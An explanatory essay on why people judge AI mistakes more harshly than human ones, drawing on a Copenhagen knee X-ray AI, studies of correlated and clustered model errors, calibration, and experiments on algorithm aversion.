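# Human and machine error: why AI mistakes are judged more harshly, and how to detect gradual degradation in time

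## What counts as an error, and a case from a Copenhagen hospital

People and machines now do much of the same work, such as reading X-rays and driving cars, and both make mistakes. Many people forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's, even where the machine makes fewer. Psychologists study why, and philosophers and lawyers argue over whether the harsher standard is reasonable. Engineers and statisticians have a separate worry, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may perform well when a hospital or carmaker starts using it but worse a year later, without anybody noticing. Both problems matter to anyone who has to decide how good a machine must be before it goes into use and when to stop using it.

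Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen installed an AI program that reads knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the wearing down of the joint. The radiology staff had spent almost a year planning the workflow with surgeons and primary-care doctors, and had tested the program against local specialists with satisfying results. On the first day of use, a local expert judged that the program had misclassified its first patient, for no obvious reason. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) recall in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* how sceptical the team became, and how much this surprised them.

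The medical risk was low because knee osteoarthritis does not threaten life, and a radiologist or a trained radiographer later reread every image. But the department was letting the program sort patients on its own, although it was intended to assist a human reader. A missed diagnosis can also send a patient for a needless MRI scan or keyhole operation.

### The survey

In February 2022, the team used an anonymous phone poll at a morning conference to ask colleagues what error rate they would accept from radiographers and radiologists reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and what rate they would accept from AI models. Radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators took part. Across the 44 people in the analysis, the mean answer was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. A paired t-test, which works on the difference between each person's two answers, gave p = 0.002. This means that if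 such staff held both to the same standard, a gap this large would turn up in about two polls out of a thousand.

Neither the human readers nor the program met the standard that the staff set for the program. In the hospital's earlier test, human readers differed from the experts on 10–14% of knees when they had only to say whether osteoarthritis was present, and the program got 13% wrong. The staff's error limit for humans falls within that 10–14% range, while their limit for the program is about half its measured error rate. Lenskjold and colleagues suspect a general lack of confidence in AI. That would fit algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well.

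The poll is weak evidence, though. It covered one department, whose staff knew AI unusually well. It recorded nothing about the respondents, so nobody can tell whether the radiologists answered differently from the secretaries. Everyone got the question about humans first, which gave them a figure to go below when they answered about AI. The team also excluded a forty-fifth respondent as an outlier, who would have tolerated errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. With that respondent included, the means become 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and a reconstruction from the published figures puts p between 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 80% answer may well have been a slip or a joke, and dropping it is defensible, but a result that depends on excluding one respondent needs support from other evidence.

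*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of physicians and the general population across Sweden. A summary of the results, *Medical AI Faces Higher Accuracy Demands*, describes a consistent expectation that AI should outperform humans. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* accepted a missed cancer far more readily from a radiologist than from an AI. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, however, patients with this eye condition ranked whole arrangements for reading their tests. Whether a human or an AI read the tests mattered little to them compared with the error rate and the presence of a second reader. Perhaps the double standard is strongest when people are asked about it directly, and weaker when they must weigh it against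 accuracy.

### Error rates and what they hide

An error rate is the share of cases that a person or a system gets wrong, measured against an agreed correct answer. It includes both false positives, where disease is reported but absent, and false negatives, where disease is missed. *AI tool performs well diagnosing knee osteoarthritis* (Morton, 2022) shows one of each from a Copenhagen hospital's test of RBknee, a program from the company Radiobotics. Radiologists grade knees on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe), and in this test, osteoarthritis began at grade 2. The hospital's consultants gave an 81-year-old man's right knee a 2, but the program gave it a 0, a false negative. They gave a 46-year-old woman's knee a 1, but the program gave it a 2, a false positive.

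Two readers of X-rays can make the same number of mistakes but do different amounts of harm. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, collected chest X-rays of 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. The X-rays of 1,231 patients showed something abnormal, and the hospitals' radiology reports had missed 158 of these. The researchers adjusted a commercial AI tool until it also missed 158. A radiologist then graded each miss by its likely consequences, without knowing whether it came from the AI or a hospital report.

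| Misses among 1,231 abnormal chest X-rays | AI tool | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (calls for urgent contact, a check of the patient's file or follow-up imaging) | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant (calls for some action) | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant (calls for no action) | 80 | 100 |
| All misses | 158 | 158 |

The tool made nearly twice as many critical misses as the radiologists. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.01), but it could easily produce the differences in the other two severity grades. Lead author Louis Lind Plesner offers a likely reason in the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024): radiologists read an image with the patient's situation in mind, and the tool does not. However, the severity grades rest on a single radiologist's judgement.

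The error rate of a tool like this depends partly on its users, who don't have to run it at that setting. The tool scores each X-ray for how likely it is to be abnormal, and users choose the score above which a human must look. A lower cut-off means fewer false negatives and more false positives. When set to catch 98% of the abnormal images, the tool correctly cleared 385 of the 730 normal ones and flagged the other 345 unnecessarily. When set to catch 99.9%, it cleared only 179. Plesner and colleagues report that at every setting that caught at least 95.4% of the abnormal images, the tool's critical misses were no more frequent than those in the radiology reports.

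When a disease or cell type is rare, the overall error rate can be very misleading. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses programs that look for plasma cells in bone marrow, where their number helps doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Plasma cells may make up only 1–15% of the cells in a sample. If they made up 5%, a program that labelled every cell as not a plasma cell would miss all of them but have an error rate of only 5%, well within the limit that the Copenhagen staff set for AI.

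The human benchmark is the human performance that people measure a machine against, such as that of the average driver or a specialist reader. Lenskjold and colleagues cite human error rates of 3–6% on general X-rays, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* gives 3–5% as the average for diagnostic images. Anyone at the conference who had those figures in mind would have found 6.8% rather lenient for a machine. It is strict only compared with the 10–14% for knees. The benchmark depends on the person as well as the task. At Frederiksberg, Morton notes, specially trained technologists do most of the routine knee readings and radiologists rarely do any, so comparing the machine with consultants holds it to a standard of reading that most patients never received.

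The accuracy doctors expect of an AI depends on its task. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked 122 Australian dermatologists how accurate an AI should be. 52% wanted an AI that helps dermatologists diagnose to equal or beat the best dermatologist, compared with 38% for an AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, a skin cancer. Only about 16% of those invited replied, so these percentages may not represent Australian dermatologists as a whole.

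### When the experts disagree

The cases so far have had a correct answer to measure against. That answer is the case's outcome, which machine-learning papers call a label. Sometimes events determine the outcome, such as whether a car hits a cyclist. A knee X-ray seldom gives such a clear answer, and in Copenhagen the outcome was another reading by someone with more experience.

Brejnebøl, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, report the test behind the hospital's figures. Radiobotics is among the authors' affiliations. Six people and the program graded 99 knees from 50 patients, and the correct grade was the one that two of the six, both consultants, agreed on after discussion. Four of the six human readers, including one of the consultants, had graded the 46-year-old woman's knee 2 or higher. The consensus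 grade was still 1, so the program's result counted as a false positive even though it matched the majority view.

This case was not unusual. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. The two consultants scored 0.89 with each other, and the program scored 0.88 with their consensus. In *Interobserver Agreement and Performance of Concurrent AI Assistance* (2024), eleven readers graded knees from three European hospitals and scored 0.77 among themselves, while the specialists who set the correct answers scored 0.84 when they worked independently. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) reports that, in diagnosis more broadly, experts often differ from one another by more than an AI differs from their consensus, and it proposes comparing the AI with the whole range of expert opinion. Several American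 health insurers approve a knee replacement only at grade 3 or 4, according to RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, so a single grade can decide whether some patients get approval.

Even with the answers fixed, the error rate depends on how errors are counted. On the same 99 knees, the program had an error rate of 13% when it only had to say whether osteoarthritis was present. When it had to give the exact grade, it got 16 knees wrong, or 16%. When a near miss earned partial credit, its accuracy was 97.8%, an error rate of about 2%. The sample is also small, so the true error rate for exact grades could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

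The effect can be far larger where the task is open-ended. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Other AI models reviewed the suspected errors. When instructed to reject any suspicion they could defensibly reject, these models upheld 9.3% of a sample. Under a more lenient instruction, they upheld 79.0% of the same sample. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

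Gitau argues that when two blood specialists disagree over a cell, neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a standard that nobody has fully written down. An accuracy of 94% then means agreement with a particular group of experts 94% of the time. Evaluators can account for this disagreement when they score a model. If six of ten experts see disease in an image, a majority vote labels it positive, just as if all ten had seen it. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, instead count such an image as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative when they tally a model's hits and misses. When they rescored several image-reading models this way, a different model came out best on a number of tasks. Current reporting guidance, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology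 AI Agreement* (2026), also recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" where the labels are uncertain.

Some machine errors can be established without relying on expert opinion. Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases*, took knee X-rays from 8,273 patients and flipped them left to right, so that a left knee looked like a right one. An approved AI tool gave the original and flipped images different arthritis grades in 13.6% of cases. Flipping an image does not change how arthritic the knee is, so at least one of the two grades was wrong in each of those cases.

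### Whether the rate will hold

Suppose the Copenhagen staff had agreed on a limit and a reference standard, and the program had met the limit. That would establish how much error people will accept from a machine, and whether they are right to accept less than from a colleague. The staff would still need to know whether the result held for newer X-rays. The 13% came from X-rays that the hospital took in September and October 2019, more than two years before the staff voted on what they would tolerate.

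Once the hospital began using the program routinely, it became a deployed model, a trained system whose outputs affect real cases. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that approved medical AI is usually locked, meaning it gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. But its error rate also depends on which X-rays it receives. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can raise the error rate even if the program stays the same, which engineers call drift. RBknee had learned from images of knees bent in a fixed position, so the hospital's X-rays, taken with patients standing in the ordinary way, already differed from its training data. The program also changes whenever its maker issues an update. In *Performance and change impact analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence tool*, Brejnebøl, Boesen and colleagues (2024) set out a plan to run two successive versions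 of RBknee on the same X-rays to find out how the update affected its performance.

The department caught the first mistake because people were still reading every image after the program. That second reading also takes up the time that the program was supposed to free for harder cases. If the hospital drops the second reading to save that time, it loses its most direct way of detecting a rise in the error rate.

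## How machine errors differ from human errors

A second reader helps only with images that the first gets wrong and the second gets right. The Copenhagen department was therefore relying on its staff and its program to make different mistakes, but comparing their error rates could not show whether they did.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that the difference is large, at least for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They say people err at the edges of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. A language model's errors seem random and don't cluster around any topic, and the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong. It might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats.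 The January 2025 essay offers no measurements, but several of its claims are testable, and researchers have since tested newer models.

### What sets errors off

People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and institutions plan for this. Schneier and Sanders point out that casinos, for example, rotate their dealers. A program doesn't tire, but it is more likely to make errors on unfamiliar inputs, such as X-rays from a new scanner.

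People and programs can also find different things hard about the same picture. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) cites research on face recognition in which people mostly went wrong because of poor light or an awkward angle, while programs were more prone to matching two different people as one. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates separate "human-like" errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, from "non-human" ones, such as taking a cat for a dog. They tested an image classifier on 18,500 photographs of cats and dogs. It named the wrong breed in 4,280 of them, and in 1,843 of those, or 43%, it also got the species wrong, which few people would do. However, the classifier used a design from 2015, so the 43% is weak evidence about current systems.

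The distinction between human and non-human errors is also less clear outside pet photographs. For skin lesions, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates count any confusion of malignant with benign as non-human. They concede that people make some of these errors too, so the label in effect marks how harmful an error is.

### Whether language-model errors are scattered

Newer evidence mostly contradicts the claim that language-model errors do not cluster. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested three models from 2026 on multiple-choice questions about documents that use words in a special sense. For instance, one real distribution contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit, and requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor had to report a similar name that was not on the list, OpenAI's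 GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it.

The researchers also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group so that they could control which words had special meanings. Without the definitions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words used in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash's error rates for the same groups were 44.2%, 25.3% and 14.8%. These errors cluster around redefined common words, which a person checking the answers might overlook because invented words seem much riskier. Wu and Xiao did not test people. A missing definition would mislead people too, though a contract lawyer would probably look for it.

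Errors also cluster in longer tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, in situations where several agents' work conflicts. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the individual checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check in 13.8% of the rounds, but it did so in 28.7%. Its failures were concentrated in the remaining rounds, apparently because it had misunderstood the whole task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and other recent models showed a similar pattern. For the top models, the clustering remained on easy and moderately difficult tasks even after the researchers adjusted for some tasks being harder than others.

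Very simple rules sometimes describe a cluster of errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on writing code in a format that compilers use. A filter that rejected three nonexistent commands caught 35.0% of the model's errors, and the best three filters together caught 51.7%.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found little evidence that models' errors cluster around missing knowledge. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge should fail every question that needs it, so Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models and 500 exam questions, the largest such pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters. One model answered "A" in 81% of its replies. After Ali moved the correct answers to different letters and counted only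 questions that a model got right every time, little structure remained. But these were small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and in a check on single models the method usually missed clusters of only nine questions. The result is a good reason to doubt that every cluster reflects missing knowledge, but it doesn't outweigh the direct evidence of clustering in the newer models.

### Confidence as a warning

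The other half of the claim, that models give no sign of ignorance, holds up better, though not completely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs and recorded their stated confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions whose evidence was buried, the models stated a confidence above 80 for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) and below 50 for only 15. Results differed a good deal between labs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 roughly matched how often it was right, though the model became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

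People are not perfectly calibrated either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Two models did better than the one human tester. Several did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right. One person is a weak human benchmark, but the result is enough to show that not every language model is inherently overconfident.

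Confidence helps people catch errors only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5. In Wu and Xiao's questions about redefined words, the confidence that DeepSeek V4 Flash stated scored 0.46, so it did not help identify wrong answers. The text gave no hint that a definition was missing, and the stated confidence did not reflect the gap. Confidence works better when the needed information is present. For Jev, a model designed to report its own confidence, the score on the invented vocabularies rose from 0.64 without an explanation of the word to 0.82 with one.

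A model's errors can be detectable even when it states no confidence. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained a second program to spot likely errors from the probabilities that an image classifier gave to each possible answer. Correcting the answers it flagged as dangerous reduced confusions between malignant and benign skin lesions by 34.1%, and between cats and dogs by only about 8%.

Models may lack the human habit of stopping when stuck. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, wrong answers from both the human solver and the better models usually fitted one or two clues and failed on the rest. When stuck, the human left the line empty, while the models mostly cycled through the same answers until they reached their output limit. The study had only one human solver.

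### Errors that repeat

Because a program doesn't tire or get annoyed, Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This removes errors that occur only some of the time. Wu and Xiao tested a simpler version, repeating each question ten times in the same words. DeepSeek V4 Flash had first answered 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The majority answer was still wrong on 142.

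The problem grows when many people use one system. A radiologist with a blind spot affects one department, but a program with a blind spot has it in every hospital that installs the program. Statisticians speak of correlated errors when errors tend to occur together. Correlation leaves the average number of errors unchanged and makes the number far less predictable:

Var = np(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ]

Here Var is the variance of the number of errors, which measures how widely that number spreads around its average. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. The number of decisions is n, and p is the probability that any one of them is wrong. The correlation between the errors in any two decisions is ρ (rho). It is 0 if an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together.

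The formula comes from scoring each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A single score has variance p(1−p), so n uncorrelated scores have a total variance of np(1−p). If the scores are correlated, each decision adds a further ρp(1−p) for each of the other n−1 decisions, which gives the term in square brackets.

Suppose that a program makes 1,000 decisions with a 5% chance of error in each. The average is 50 errors whatever the correlation.

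| Correlation ρ | Average errors | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 47.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 522 | 22.8 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 4,793 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 47,500 | 217.9 |

With no correlation, about 95% of such batches would contain between 36 and 64 errors. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 69 around a mean of 50. Since a batch can't have fewer than zero errors, this means that most batches have relatively few errors and a few have very many. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for correlated counts, more than a third of batches would have fewer than ten errors, and about one in twenty would have more than 200. At ρ = 1, which describes 1,000 identical copies given the same input, either every copy is wrong or none is.

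Correlation also makes a good record weaker evidence that a machine is reliable. For estimating an error rate, 1,000 decisions with ρ = 0.1 are about as informative as ten independent ones, since the bracket in the formula comes to 100.9. A hospital that tests a program on 1,000 images from one scanner in one month may therefore learn much less than the number of images suggests. The same arithmetic applies when several safeguards weaken together. Whether correlation justifies holding machines to a stricter standard is a separate question.

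### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models from different companies might seem to solve the problem. The evidence suggests that it helps less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from over 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

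Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a well-written wrong answer can tempt any test-taker. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and xAI's Grok, on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the behaviour of the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They scored the pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose ordinary writing shared the most patterns, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten it, averaged 0.167. The least similar pairs averaged 0.086, which is about half as much but still above chance.

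Wu and Xiao also found heavy overlap between models' errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6 Astra failed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

The most striking figure comes from forecasting and needs the most careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. For each question, Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. These errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, compared with a typical range of 0.1–0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Because the models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the suspicious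 questions and got 0.78.

But both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, which alone raises the correlation. If two forecasters who know nothing choose probabilities independently, scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions resolve to yes, their errors will correlate at 0.86. So a correlation of 0.77 does not by itself show that the models share biases, and the human range is a fair comparison only if it was calculated the same way on similar questions. The leaderboard studies are better evidence of shared mistakes.

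Shared judgements can also affect people who never chose to use a model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Part of this gap may come from applicants who were a poor fit for the job rather than from model errors.

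### Whether people and models fail on the same cases

If models resemble one another, a person may be a better check on a model than a second model is. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tested this using judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether a statement was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each item unaided, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, both less than a year old when the team collected the ratings in July and August 2026.

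The people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but not always on the same items. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. Among robot tasks with clearly specified actions, for example, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe tasks, accepting 15 that people had needlessly refused.

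Human and machine errors still overlapped. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the share of errors that people could correct may be smaller in ordinary work.

In the same study, Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's with 0.68. Agreement among the three human raters had an AUROC of 0.64, which complicates the idea that people signal their ignorance better than models do.

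*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, November 2026) found that machine errors can be surprisingly similar to human ones. The study used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. People's most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

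The researchers took thousands of wrong answers from people and from two models, Qwen3.5-27B (early 2026) and GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025). For each answer, they searched for a short program that would produce it, starting from the correct program and changing a few lines. The programs that reproduced wrong answers tended to be simpler than the correct one, for people and models alike. Picking the wrong feature, as in the example, was the most common error for both groups. It made up 45% of the human errors that the researchers could reproduce and 64% of Qwen's. Classifiers trained to tell human errors from Qwen's did not reliably beat chance.

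This is evidence against the view that machine errors are nothing like human ones. But it covers only about half of the wrong answers, because the search failed on the rest, and the stranger errors are probably among those. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The puzzle-by-puzzle correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 among the models. Three of the four model set-ups were GPT-OSS-120B at different levels of effort, which partly explains the higher figures. Still, the result is consistent with that of Shi and colleagues. A person and a model can make the same kind of mistake on different cases, and a second reader needs to err on different cases from the first.

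### Learning from a mistake

A radiologist who finds out about a missed fracture may look harder at the next wrist, but a locked program, which doesn't change with use, will repeat its mistake whenever it gets the same image. Most language models don't permanently learn from a correction during a conversation either. The correction helps while it remains in the text the model is working from, and after that only if the surrounding software has stored it.

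When Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the missing definitions, its accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. When they instead asked it to explain the words from its own knowledge first, its accuracy reached only 71%, because it fixed 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones.

When a radiologist learns from a mistake, colleagues do not benefit unless somebody passes the lesson on. A developer who updates a program can correct the same mistake in every hospital that uses it at once, though a faulty update spreads just as fast.

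## Why people lose confidence in a machine after one mistake

One more mistake should barely change anyone's opinion of a well-tested program. In the Copenhagen hospital's earlier test, the knee program had misjudged whether osteoarthritis was present in 13 of 99 knees. If the first patient's result was an error of the same kind, the estimated error rate rose from 13.1% to 14.0% (14 of 100). The team's scepticism grew by much more than that. Some extra doubt was reasonable, because an unexplained error on the first day could mean that the installation had gone wrong and the earlier test no longer applied. But in experiments, psychologists have seen people abandon a machine that was working as designed and forecasting better than they were.

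Losing confidence in a machine after one mistake is called algorithm aversion, a term scholars define in different ways, according to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. Some use it only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option available, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, tie it to mistakes, saying that people who see an algorithm err trust and use it less than they would a person who erred.

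Losing confidence in a machine after it makes a mistake is different from disliking machines in general. A patient who would rather talk to a doctor, however accurate the machine, has that preference before seeing any results. To measure the effect of the mistakes, an experimenter has to compare people who have watched the machine perform with people who have not.

### A paid choice between a model and a person

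Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, made that comparison. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real former student, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

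The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. In the human condition, participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each one. In the model condition, they saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. In the model-and-human condition, they made their own forecasts and also saw the model's. The control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had ten new students to forecast and would earn $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

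The model was the better choice in every condition. In Study 1, it would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform chose it far less often than people who had not. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not make people significantly less likely to choose those forecasts.

Four more studies varied the set-up. In the airline task, people ranked American states by number of departing passengers, and the human forecasters' average error was nearly twice the model's.

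| Study | Participants | Forecasting task | Alternative to the model | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Student success | Own forecasts | About 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | Student success | Own forecasts | No comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | About 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | About 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | Student success | Another participant's forecasts | About 23 points |

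The last column compares people who saw both forecasters perform with people who never saw the model perform. Its figures are approximate, reconstructed from the published test statistics and group sizes.

Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both forecasters perform, 610 saw the model make the smaller errors on average. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a chance could explain the difference (p = 0.11). People were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, which suggests that resistance may be strongest among those whose work the machine would replace.

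A general dislike of machines does not explain these results, because the control group in Study 1 was more confident in the model (3.04 out of 5) than in its own forecasts (2.70). People who had watched only the model were about equally confident in the model (2.49) and in their own forecasts (2.60). Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

In Study 1, watching the model perform lowered people's confidence in it and brought their estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth. The control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. People who had seen it perform guessed 28% or 37%, depending on whether they had also made forecasts themselves. The true figure was about 18%, judging by the model's average earnings of $1.78 over ten forecasts. People went wrong in comparing the model with human forecasters,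 because participants' own forecasts came that close only about 14% of the time.

### Whether machines lose more than people do

The participants in those studies had watched 10 or 15 forecasts, many of them very inaccurate. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, looked at a single error. In the first of two experiments, with 189 people, participants preferred an algorithmic financial adviser to a human one. In the second, 294 people took advice over three rounds, and one inaccurate recommendation substantially reduced their trust. The accuracy of the advice accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust, which is conventionally considered a large effect. People who knew more about finance reacted more strongly. The second experiment varied the accuracy of the advice and the explanation that followed, but it did not include a human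 adviser who made the same error, so it can't show that people would have forgiven a person.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included both. In one of its experiments, 263 people discussed five reasoning questions by text message with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser argued for the right answer in either all of the first four conversations or only two of them. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer.

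| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Agreed with the language model on the fifth | Agreed with the human on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 51% |
| Half correct | 55% | 45% |

A poor record reduced the language model's persuasiveness by 35 percentage points and the human's by six, though the human's drop could be due to chance. But the model started out more persuasive. People gave in to it in 83% of first-round disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers, so its larger drop may not be evidence of the double standard. Even with half its answers wrong, the model was about as persuasive as a person who had been right every time.

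The advisers' identity may not be the whole explanation either. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was human. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. The human advisers also argued less well. When their assigned answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Participants may have given them less credit for a good record because their explanations were poor.

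Confidence fell only when people found out about the errors. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, which used an earlier OpenAI model, some participants never saw the correct answers. On the last question, the model persuaded 48% of these participants if it had been wrong every time before and 38% if it had been right every time, a difference that chance could explain.

People can be less upset by a machine's mistake than by a person's and still lose confidence in the machine and stop using it. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, a study of 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors did. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that consumers were more forgiving of failed marketing algorithms than of people.

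### Expecting perfection

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people expected a model to forecast better than they could themselves. This contradicts an old explanation for algorithm aversion, which holds that people want perfect forecasts and believe only a human could deliver them. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were six for the model and two for the participants. People who had watched the model perform expected it to get about 15 right, half the control group's estimate.

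High expectations therefore help explain why the model's errors reduced people's confidence more than human errors did. But some of the effect remained among people who still thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. In that group, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

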